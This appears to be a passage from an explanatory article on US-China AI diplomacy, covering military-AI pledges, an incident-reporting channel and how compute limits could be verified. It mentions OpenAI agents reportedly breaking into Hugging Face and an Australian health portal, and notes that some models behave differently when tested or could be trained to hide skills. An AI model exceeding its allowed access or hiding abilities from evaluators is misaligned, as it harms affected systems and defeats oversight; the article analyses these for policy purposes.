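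Bessent announced the most specific result on television the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". A moment later he said that no *major* military operation should begin without a human, a much weaker promise that would permit a drone to pick its own target in a small attack. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reports his remarks, mentions no progress on exchanging test methods or setting up the incident channel.

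The pledge appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen pledge covers far more weapons but is vaguer. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. Without precise limits, he thinks, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Humans would then still be involved, but only to carry out its recommendations.

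### What counts as an incident?

The incident channel is the most practical part of the September agreement and the least defined. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. The announcements also leave out who would report an incident, how soon, and whether AI companies would have to tell their own government first.

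Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and said anything involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

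These choices would have mattered if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face. Triolo's threshold would have required Washington to warn Beijing, but Chan's might not have, since no hospital or power station stopped working. OpenAI says it took about a week after the attack to find that its agents were probably responsible, so Washington could not have given a prompt warning under either rule.

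Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. California's SB 53 already requires this, but it gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger, and the reports go to a state office. A federal hotline needs faster reporting. A channel between only the US and China also leaves out other countries, such as Australia, which has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals.

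A government could also use the channel to send a false warning. It could attack a rival's power grid on purpose and then call the attack an accident, and the victim would have to decide quickly whether to believe it. Without a channel, the victim would still face that doubt, but with less information.

### Would China match American restraint?

There is good evidence that China's leaders care more about using AI widely than about building superintelligence. The AI Plus plan sets targets for adoption, and when Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he stressed practical applications. Chan and other analysts interpret Chinese policy this way. If they are right, Beijing would give up less than Washington under a limit on the very largest training runs, because a country can put AI into factories and hospitals without having the world's best model.

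But some of this preference may be due to the shortage of chips. A government that can't win a contest in computing power has good reason to say it is pursuing other goals, and China might change its mind if Huawei's chip output grew tenfold. There is also direct evidence of higher ambitions. In its 2017 AI plan, China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Politburo called for attention to artificial general intelligence in April 2023. DeepSeek was founded to build human-level AI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named artificial superintelligence as the ultimate goal, while his company was investing 380 billion yuan (over $50 billion) in AI and cloud computing. Companies don't speak for the Communist Party, but the party has let them pursue these aims.

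Chinese leaders do talk about the dangers of AI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that you can't accelerate with confidence if the brakes don't work. That April, Xi warned of unprecedented risks and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. A Chinese AI safety framework issued that September discusses the possibility that humans lose control. Speeches are easy to make, however, and Remler could not find Chinese papers on biological testing, which suggests that laboratory practice lags far behind the speeches. But Zhipu did hold back GLM-5.3 for two weeks over its hacking ability, so at least one Chinese developer has accepted a short delay for safety.

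Beijing shows no interest in slowing down on American terms. State media treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt at containment. After the September visit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the "fairness" China wants in the relationship includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Global Times' *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-US relationship*. He was talking about the whole relationship, but a plan to slow down while keeping the American lead "as large as possible" clearly conflicts with that principle. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington restricted access to rented chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who see such curbs as a threat to the détente.

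China would probably refuse a deal that fixed it in second place. Whether it would accept equal limits on particular dangers is unknown, because Washington has not publicly offered any. The claim that China will never match American restraint is therefore untested. Trump told the same Asia-Pacific summit that America opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and Chinese officials could quote that as proof that America won't slow down either.

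### What each side would have to check

Suppose the two governments agreed to train no model with more than 10^26 operations and to test every powerful model before release. Each would have to know how many chips the other had, where its large data centres were, what they were running, and whether it was testing its models honestly.

| What to check | From outside | With inspectors or devices on chips | What can still escape |
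|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Size of chip plants, customs and sales records | Serial numbers, signals that show location | Chips that nobody declared |
| Large data centres | Satellite images of buildings, cooling and power supply | Chip counts, readings of power and network traffic | Small sites, rooms inside ordinary facilities |
| Work on the chips | Whether the site is busy | Usage records, repeating parts of a training run | Better methods, small experiments |
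| Tests before release | Only the abilities of models already released | Supervised tests of a sealed copy | Secret models, models that hide their abilities |

Declared chips are the easy part. Inspectors don't have to examine all of them. If a share f of the chips on a list is missing and inspectors look for n chips chosen at random, the probability that they find at least one missing is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

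If 1 percent of the chips on a list are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of discovering that some are missing, whether the list has a hundred thousand entries or a million.

But sampling chips from China's declared list can't reveal chips that were never on it. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 differ by about 1.3 million, enough chips to fill thirteen data centres of 100,000 each. China could declare a low number, and America would have trouble proving it wrong.

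A device on the chip could confirm its location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. Someone could delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but couldn't make it look closer without stealing the secret code inside it.

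The harder problem is who would build the tracking device. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any, but Beijing would be unlikely to welcome an American tracking device on every chip. Huawei's chips would need one too, and Washington would not trust a device that Huawei had made alone. There are also millions of chips already in use without such a device.

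Satellites can find large data centres, which is nearly enough to verify a limit of 10^26 operations per training run. Under the assumptions analysts use to estimate compute when there is no agreement, a hidden site with 5,000 chips, drawing about 7.5 megawatts, would need 19 months to reach the limit. A site with 50,000 chips could reach it in two months, but it would draw 75 megawatts and be hard to hide. A developer could also link ten small sites, though slow connections between them would lengthen the training run.

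The difficulty grows every year. If Amodei's guess is right that the computation needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, a fixed limit allows better models each year. To hold ability constant, the two governments would have to cut the limit fourfold each year, and after three years it would stand at 1.6 × 10^24 operations, less than half of what DeepSeek used for V3. A site the size of DeepSeek's, with about 2,000 chips and 3 megawatts, could exceed that limit in about three weeks, and satellites would not detect it. An agreement based on counting large data centres might therefore work for only a few years.

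Checking what the chips are doing is harder still. From outside, a data centre that serves millions of users looks much like one that trains a model. Even from inside, the two are now harder to tell apart, because the kind of reinforcement learning that produced R1 consists largely of a model generating answers, as it does for users.

The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were working on, and the developer would hand over a record of the training run. Inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen parts of the run and compare the results with the fingerprints, which a forged record wouldn't match. Nobody has publicly shown this working in a large data centre whose owner wants to cheat, and repeating a run requires access to data and code that developers guard closely.

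Tests before release are simpler if both sides agree which model they are testing. The developer can publish a hash, a short string computed from the model's weights that changes if any weight changes. Inspectors can then tell whether the released model is the one they examined. But some models behave differently when they detect a test, and a developer could train one to hide a skill. A rule about releases also does not cover models that a company keeps for its own research, which are the ones that worry Amodei most.

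None of these checks would reveal a better training method, so a laboratory that learned to train models with a tenth of the compute could stay within every chip limit and still pull ahead.

### How good does verification have to be?

Verification only has to catch a serious violation before the cheating country has gained too much. If both countries promise to develop AI at half speed and one secretly continues at full speed, it gains half a month on the other for every month it goes undetected. If China did this and America found out after six months, a seven-month American lead would have shrunk to four months. Under a complete halt, the same violation would gain China six months and leave America with a one-month lead.

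A mild agreement can therefore work with weak verification, while a full moratorium needs very good verification or a long lead. This supports starting with modest limits. The calculation assumes that a secret programme can run at full speed, which overstates how fast a cheat could move, because a secret programme can't easily buy chips, recruit openly or test its models on the public.

Beijing also worries that the other side would cheat, and it is in a worse position because China is already behind. If both countries agreed to develop AI at half speed and America continued at full speed for six months, a seven-month Chinese lag would grow to ten months. But American companies talk to the press, employees publish open letters when they resign, and Congress publishes export records, so China can learn a great deal about American AI without sending inspectors.

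### Spies and inspectors

Secret intelligence has exposed cheating before. In 1983 American satellites found a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke a treaty on missile defence. Moscow denied the violation for years before admitting it in 1989.

The treaty against biological weapons is a better comparison for AI, because a weapons laboratory looks like any other laboratory from above. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, which had no provision for inspections, in 1972 and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western agencies suspected this but had little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Proof of a secret training run at a Chinese AI company would probably also have to come from an insider, such as an engineer.

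Governments find it awkward to use intelligence from a secret source. If the CIA learned of a forbidden training run from a document that only twelve people had seen, showing the document to Beijing would put those twelve people under suspicion. Keeping it secret would leave Washington with an accusation that other countries had no reason to believe. Governments usually compromise by using the tip to look for evidence they can show, for instance by pointing a satellite at the right building or asking for an inspection there. This takes time, which is a problem because one country's lead over another in AI is short.

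Inspections create the opposite problem, since the host may suspect, perhaps correctly, that the inspectors are spies. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to listen to the Iraqi government's communications. The temptation to spy would be greater with AI, because an inspector who checks a training run properly may see the methods that make the model good, whereas one can count missiles without learning how to build them.

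Suspicion was already high when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A week earlier, Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over a relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing called the allegation a smear. Chinese engineers inspecting an OpenAI data centre would face at least as much hostility in Congress as American engineers would face in Hangzhou.

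Cold War arms control offers a partial precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites when they were checking compliance, and not to hide forbidden weapons from them. A similar promise about large data centres would require little of either country, and it would make building one inside a mountain grounds for suspicion.

### What the two sides can do without much trust

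Sceptics of the dialogue have a strong case. Amodei himself wants coordination with authoritarian governments only as far as democracies can verify it, and the evidence above suggests they can't verify much. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He told a panel that China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Safety talks could also serve as cover for espionage, because experts who discuss how models fail reveal something about how those models work. Trump has said he doesn't want to share America's technological lead with China.

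These objections are much stronger against a joint slowdown than against Bessent's modest agenda. A country that gets a warning about a runaway agent can check it by examining its own networks, without inspecting anyone's data centre or giving up any of its lead. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union, which trusted each other no more than Washington and Beijing do now, agreed to tell each other at once about accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon. McGuire also acknowledges that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

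Sharing test methods is slightly riskier. A set of questions that measures whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains dangerous knowledge, and a developer who has the questions can train a model to pass. But the two sides could explain how they run tests without sharing the questions. CAISI publishes some of its methods, so Chinese officials can already read those. Many American companies run Chinese open-weight models, so they would also benefit if Chinese developers tested those models better.

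Incident channels often fail because one side doesn't answer. When the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods if it protects sensitive information, and he would give it its own technical staff. The two governments could test the channel by rehearsing a case like Hugging Face before a real incident requires a response within hours.
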